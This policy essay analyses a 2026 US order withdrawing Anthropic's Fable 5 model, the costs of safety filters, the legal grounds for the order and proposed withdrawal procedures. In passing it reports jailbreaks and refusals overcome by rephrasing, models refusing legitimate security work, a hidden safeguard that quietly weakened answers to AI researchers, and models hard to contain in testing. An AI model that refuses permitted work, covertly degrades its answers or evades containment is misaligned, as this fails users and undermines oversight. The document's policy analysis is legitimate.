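The ledger also understates the benefit considerably because, as Cornelißen points out, it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. A company with a paid security team can act on findings quickly, as Mozilla did with its 271 findings, but even then it can't safely leave the repairs to the model. When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few fixed the original flaw but broke something else.

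### What 18 days without the models cost

The public figures show no clear effect of the shutdown on patching. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the dashboard as listing 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on May 22. Garrity found 421 patches listed in early September, and the count had reached 629 by November 2. It rose by about 22 patches a week between May 22 and early September, a period that includes the shutdown, and by about 26 a week from then until November 2.

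Three readings are too few to show an 18-day dip, and patches often come long after the reports. The backlog is better evidence. On May 22, maintainers already had about 1,500 reported flaws left to fix, more than a year's work at 22 a week. Losing a tool that finds more flaws would hardly have slowed their patching.

Companies that fix their own code quickly stood to lose more from the shutdown. At the rate of 423 security fixes a month that Mozilla reached in April, a company would complete about 250 in 18 days. That is a generous upper limit on the fixes delayed, because such a company would also have a backlog and other ways of finding flaws. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, called the shutdown reckless but named no Firefox fix that it had delayed. He also acknowledged that defenders most lack the capacity to sort through reports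 and patch flaws.

An 18-day delay does harm only if an attacker uses the flaw during that time. A ban lasting many months would do much more harm, because programmers would keep adding new flaws while defenders worked through their backlogs.

The order may also have done lasting damage to foreign customers' trust. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as evidence that people couldn't rely on US models. Z.ai's shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, though the new model itself may explain some of that rise. In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, says the US harms its own security if its allies can't use the best tools to protect their critical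 infrastructure.

Some security experts feared that US developers would respond by removing abilities that defenders rely on. Anthropic tightened its filters in July, but in September it let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, so the fear has not come true there.

### Why most flagged sessions are harmless

Filters let most people keep using the model, but they flag many innocent users because attackers are so rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and that a filter catches 99 of those and flags 5% of the rest. (These inputs are invented.)

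| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

The filter misses only one malicious session, but about 1 in 500 flagged sessions is malicious. Catching the missed session would barely change that ratio. Cutting the share of harmless sessions flagged from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 1 in 50, so a provider that wants more of its flags to be correct should reduce false positives.

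Closing an account over a single flag would be unfair. Repeated flags would be better evidence if the filter made its mistakes at random. In that case, if the same numbers described users instead of sessions and each user had three sessions, the filter would flag about 125 harmless users and 97 malicious ones in all three. But real mistakes aren't random, because a security researcher may ask risky-looking questions every day. A provider that automatically closed accounts after three flags would mostly punish people in such jobs.

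### Fallback and refusal

If the filter refuses every flagged request, 49,995 harmless sessions in the example fail. If it instead falls back to a weaker model whose answers are worth 90% as much to those users, the loss is equivalent to about 5,000 failed sessions. Refusal is especially disruptive in a long coding task, where one blocked step can hold up all the work that depends on it.

The fallback also adds little risk if the weaker model is already available to the public. A blocked attacker gets an answer from Opus 4.8, but could have asked it directly. The fallback makes a wide safety margin much easier to justify, because most of the people wrongly blocked hardly notice a difference.

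Users notice being diverted to a weaker model only when they need something that the stronger one alone can do. Mythos 5 produced ten times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, so a penetration tester diverted to Opus 4.8 would lose about nine tenths of them. Cloudflare's experience suggests that a defender who only wants to find flaws would lose less.

### Security work and ordinary coding

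A filter that diverts few sessions overall can still heavily affect one profession. If 4% of all sessions are security work and the filter diverts every one of them, 96% of sessions are unaffected, but security staff lose the model for their main job. Something similar happened at Fable 5's launch, when Anthropic deliberately blocked many harmless security requests, including searches for vulnerabilities. The guardrails were so strict that the open letter's signatories called them a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day".

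The earlier comparison between bans and safeguards assumed that safeguards block only a tenth of defensive use (L = 0.1). When there are few substitutes and the safeguards hold, safeguards yield 64 − 30L and a ban yields 46, so the ban is better if safeguards block more than 60% of defensive use. It is unclear whether Fable 5's filters blocked that much, since they still allowed debugging and patching, which also protect people. The formula also leaves out every use of the model besides defence, all of which a ban stops too.

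The July classifier flags more harmless requests from programmers in order to block a technique that Anthropic itself considered harmless. Anthropic doesn't say how many more it flags, but in the example of a million sessions, each extra percentage point would divert about 10,000 more harmless ones.

Models also refuse some legitimate security work on their own, even without added filters. Cloudflare's copy of Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards of public models but still turned down some requests. In one case, it refused to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another, it confirmed several serious memory flaws but refused to write a demonstration exploit until Cloudflare framed the request differently. Cloudflare gives no overall refusal rate. Such inconsistent refusals waste honest users' time and give little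 protection, since an attacker can also rephrase a request.

### Biology

Biologists lost more to safeguards than to the shutdown. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so they were already getting Opus 4.8 for most of their biology questions. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the filter.

Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. For the update, staff rewrote the rules that define allowed and blocked content, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Health professionals also began to get more help with clinical tasks.

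The 85% figure is based on the number of requests, regardless of their value. A student's homework question and a drug developer's question about a new molecule each count as one fallback, and the update mainly helped with questions like the student's. Fable 5 still diverts specialist questions, and Anthropic concedes that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine, so by its own account it is still blocking some of the most valuable work. Professionals who need more have to apply for vetted access.

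### The hidden limits on AI development

One safeguard in Anthropic's Fable 5 at first operated without telling users. According to the system card, the model would recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and give less effective help. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised on June 11, two days after the launch, according to a Wired report that Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

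Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. It could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. But a hidden false positive does far more harm than a visible one. A researcher who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may abandon a good idea or publish a wrong result, and has no reason to try another model or complain. Even researchers who never get a weakened answer have to wonder whether they can trust a disappointing one.

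Anthropic kept the limits but stopped hiding them. Flagged requests now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they do in cybersecurity and biology. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop blocking this kind of work altogether.

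## When is a full withdrawal justified, and who should decide?

US law has no procedure designed for withdrawing an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls instead, and lawyers disagree about whether these apply to a model that never leaves its provider's servers.

### The legal basis for the June order

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which limit what US companies may send abroad. BIS can privately tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the delay of publishing a rule and inviting comments. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out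 that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a fixed group of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the order covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. A Canadian paralegal, for example, lost access. Lutnick also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law suits a broad order better, but the Commerce Department would still have to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

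If a company in California gives controlled source code to a French engineer in its own office, the regulations treat this as an export to France, even though the code never crosses a border. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it requires a "release" of technology or source code. The dispute is about whether a model's answer to a foreigner's prompt counts as a release.

Model weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the model.

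The government could instead argue that some of the models' answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such answers or items.

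That leaves access to the running model. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can copy some of the model's abilities by distillation. But in a similar situation, BIS does not count giving a foreigner a finished program inside the United States as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export law, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far.

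The order's legal basis was therefore firm for controlling the weights, which Anthropic was not giving to customers, but doubtful for stopping ordinary use.

### The case for acting first

Some export lawyers think the department was right to act before settling the facts. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a sweeping suspension is the cautious choice when a jailbreak might give foreigners a dangerous capability. Officials stop the export first and judge the technical merits later because nobody can take back what a foreign government has learned. Loveless finds this persuasive but asks how serious a flaw must be to justify a suspension, who decides, and what chance the company gets to respond.

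The earlier invented example shows how strong the evidence needs to be. With few substitutes, a model with safeguards yields +61 a month if the safeguards hold and +5 if they fail. If p is the chance that they have failed, keeping the model online yields 61 − 56p on average, while a ban yields +46. The two are equal when p is 15/56, or about 0.27, so officials who put the chance of failure above 27% should withdraw the model without waiting for proof. If each attacker could do twice as much harm, the threshold would fall to about 3%.

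When attackers have many substitutes for the model, however, keeping it online yields −2 and a ban yields −20.5, even if the safeguards have certainly failed. Better evidence of a bypass therefore doesn't strengthen the case for a ban if most attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

Acting first also becomes harder to defend the longer a ban lasts. When there are few substitutes and the safeguards work, a mistaken ban causes a loss of 15 units a month, which is 1.5 units over three days and 9 over the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline. Loveless's argument therefore supports an emergency stop with a quick technical review much better than an open-ended stop.

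### The lawsuit

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion says the business was seriously hurt when its staff in Canada lost access.

Legion's central claim is that the order exceeded both the export statute and the emergency-powers statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The emergency-powers statute lets a president restrict many dealings with foreigners but exempts "informational materials", and Legion argues that this exemption covers Fable 5 and its answers. Legion also relies on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.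 That doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

The court does not appear to have ruled in Legion's case. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of what Legion wanted the court to undo. US courts usually don't decide disputes that are over, though Legion could argue that this one isn't, because Lutnick reserved the power to bring the controls back.

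Anthropic never challenged the order in court. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may get a faster and better result by cooperating with regulators than by suing. That is sensible advice for any one company, but if every developer follows it, the courts may never decide whether the government has the power to issue such orders.

### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a gentler approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

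Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, so the review can come before even the first vetted defenders get the model. The government also helps choose the trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. The administration reportedly cut the review period from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

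The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several gaps in a voluntary scheme. A major developer may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or 30 days may be too short to find the danger. The order also provided no new money for the work.

In practice, review soon became hard to refuse. OpenAI, which had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, got clearance for a broad launch only on July 8, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that every developer now faces the threat of export controls. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the scheme as involuntary licensing in all but name. Cooperation doesn't guarantee that a developer will be spared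 either, since Anthropic had given the government an early look at its model and still received the June letter.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration had finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. A coalition from the left and right asked for its publication, and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview given to companies (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still secret in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

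Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to look less capable. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines, the general criteria or a company's right to appeal. Without those rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials rejected a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that, before an election, secretly counts its own party as a trusted partner but not the opposing party.

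### Withdraw until the fault is repaired

The administration's position is strongest for a model whose safety depends on its safeguards. If a trusted tester bypasses them, the developer should have to show that the vulnerability is small, because attackers may find it while officials and the developer are still arguing. In June, officials also had no statute that gave them a milder remedy.

Peter Swire, the former White House adviser, told Stokel-Walker that the government's real goal was to block use by everyone, including Americans. If so, officials wanted the shutdown and used nationality only as the legal means to achieve it. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it.

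But the government left GPT-5.5 online even though AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it, a more serious kind of failure than the one Amazon reported. The officials answered that only Mythos was so capable. That is reasonable, but it means a credible bypass justifies withdrawal only if it unlocks an exceptional ability, and nobody has publicly shown that Amazon's technique unlocked one.

### Withdraw only through a process set by law

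Anthropic wants the government to follow a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" before it blocks a model. Dario Amodei had argued that the government should have this kind of blocking power days before Lutnick's letter arrived. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he wanted outside assessors to judge the risk and the law to protect companies from favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

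Anthropic has good reason to worry about arbitrary decisions. In August a judge called the Pentagon's measures against the company illegal and baseless, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The ruling shows why a company in conflict with one part of a government may distrust a secret decision by another, but it isn't evidence that the June order was retaliation, because it concerned a different department and dispute. The Commerce Department itself had a testing agreement with Anthropic while the Pentagon was treating the company as a security risk, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

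Anthropic's position is weak because the process it wants doesn't exist yet. A company that accepts only a future law can keep selling a dangerous model until Congress passes one. Rasser, who works at a US technology policy organisation, proposes a statute that would meet both sides' main concerns. A new agency would review models for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. Independent testers would have to confirm the finding, and the order would lapse unless the agency published a written decision explaining its reasons within 30 days.

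Rasser would also give the agency remedies short of a shutdown:

| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate extra help for misuse | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a repair |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

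Three days is too short to evaluate a new model from scratch, but Rasser's agency would already have tested the model before release and would be checking only one claim. In June, a prepared team could probably have repeated Amazon's tasks on other models in that time.

The government doesn't have a team of that size. According to Rasser, CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. One estimate he cites is that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. The commerce secretary can also dismiss CAISI's leader at will, so Rasser wants fixed terms and protected funding. Those measures would not remove politics from the decision, but favouritism would be easier to prove in a published decision that a court can review than in a phone call between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary.

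### Control conduct, not tools

Other critics would punish break-ins, theft and sabotage but leave the tools unrestricted. The June 2 executive order already does some of this by directing the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This approach places no burden on defenders and doesn't require officials to guess what a user intends. Its supporters can point to the US attempt to control encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private.

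Swire compares the June order to US rules from the early 1990s that treated encryption products as munitions and tightly restricted their export. Those rules created an awkward split between what people could use at home and what they could share abroad. The Clinton administration loosened many of the controls later in the decade. By then, they were hard to enforce because anybody could copy encryption software. For example, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and it soon spread to other countries.

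Parts of the comparison fit well. Like those rules, the June order separated users by nationality rather than by what they were doing, and allies lost protection. According to Chatham House, the European Union had just secured access to Mythos after weeks of talks when the order took it away. Foreign developers could also offer substitutes, as Moonshot did within five months. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, though they favour better regulation at home.

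But a hosted model is easier to control than published code. Nobody could switch off the copies of PGP already on people's computers, whereas Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone within hours. A provider can also block one request and answer the next, which the developer of an encryption program could not do. The balance of benefits differs too. Encryption mainly protects its user, though it also gives criminals secrecy, while a working exploit gives its user a way into somebody else's system.

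A government might easily shut down a hosted model but struggle to defend the decision in court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still class limits on open release or on access to a hosted model as prior restraints, meaning government barriers to speech before it happens. US courts are very suspicious of prior restraints.

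The encryption comparison applies almost completely to open-weight models, since governments can punish misuse but can't recall the weights. Punishment alone is still a poor plan for the worst cases, such as a pandemic, because it can't undo the harm.

### Do not release, or do not build

Some people think a withdrawal comes too late. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superhuman AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

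Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have similar doubts and no longer believe that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November 24. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the gap between the power of AI and people's control over it is widening. Axios says staff are debating whether to keep future models internal, sell narrower products to a limited group, or stop training more powerful ones, as relayed in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

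The best argument for this position is that it addresses dangers that access rules can't. The sources told Axios that some models were hard or even impossible to contain during internal testing. If a model might break out of a test, vetting customers or taking the public version offline won't prevent it. Keeping the model internal still leaves the risks of theft and accidents, and the only way to remove those is not to train it.

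That decision also has the greatest downside, because society would lose the defensive work and medical research along with the danger, and developers elsewhere could continue if only one country imposed a ban. The staff's accounts are anonymous and describe models that outsiders can't examine. They are a strong reason for independent testing inside the laboratories before any release. They don't help much in judging whether the government should have withdrawn Fable 5, because the dispute in June was about what people might do with the model, not whether Anthropic could control it.

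### The December request to pause cryptography research

The next dispute was about research. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on breaking encryption and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei gives a similar account and adds that it is unclear whether every laboratory complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. On December 8, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing the reports.

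In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They announced no pause and are keeping their existing models available to the public, while adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

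Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December weaknesses are in encryption that people rely on now, so publishing the methods could help attackers before anyone has replaced it. Replacement is slow. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses in the first half of 2027, and they call that schedule aggressive.

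A pause might have kept a dangerous discovery from existing in a form somebody could steal. The companies answer that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing honest research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Their approach seems better for weaknesses they have already found, because a pause would not remove those. The choice is harder for future work, because each new result adds to what a thief could take, and the move to newer standards can go ahead without more results.

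The episode also shows a problem with letting the NSA decide alone. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the strongest models and handle an encryption crisis. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that everyone else needs to repair. It should advise on the danger, but another body should help decide when to tell the public.

### Five tests for a withdrawal

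CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, asks who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what evidence and through what process. The arguments above suggest five things that the evidence should cover:

- Severity: what could someone do with the capability that the bypass unlocks? A graded scale such as the one Anthropic proposes for jailbreaks is more useful here than the fact that a bypass exists.
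- Lack of substitutes: could attackers get the same help from another model or tool? Testers should try the same tasks on rival models before an order continues beyond its first few days.
- Speed of repair: how long would the model stay exposed, and could the provider block the affected requests in the meantime? If a temporary block works, the provider doesn't need to take the model offline.
- Reversibility: could people recover from the harm if officials wait, and could users recover if officials act wrongly? A hosted model can return, but a published method for making a pathogen can't be withdrawn.
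- Cost to defenders: who would lose protection, and could vetted users keep access?

The first two tests matter most for whether to withdraw. If attackers can get a severe capability elsewhere, the right response is to repair whatever it threatens faster, while a unique but minor capability needs only a patch. Repair speed mainly determines how long an order should last. A temporary block would have been awkward in June because Amazon's technique looked like ordinary programming. Sending all code-repair requests to Opus 4.8 for two weeks would have annoyed many programmers, but it would have left Fable 5 available for everything else.

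No single party has all the evidence. The provider may be able to tell from its records whether anyone has used the bypass, intelligence agencies may know who is looking for it, and independent testers can compare the model with its rivals. It makes sense to let a designated official order a stop for a few days on partial evidence, then require independent testers to confirm the danger and allow a court to review the decision.

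A full withdrawal might pass all the tests if a universal jailbreak produced reliable instructions for making a pandemic pathogen, no other model could produce them, and the provider could not block the requests. Officials should stop that model within the hour, even though doctors and programmers would also lose access. If the provider could completely disable the model's biology answers that afternoon, officials should let it restore the rest of the model that evening.
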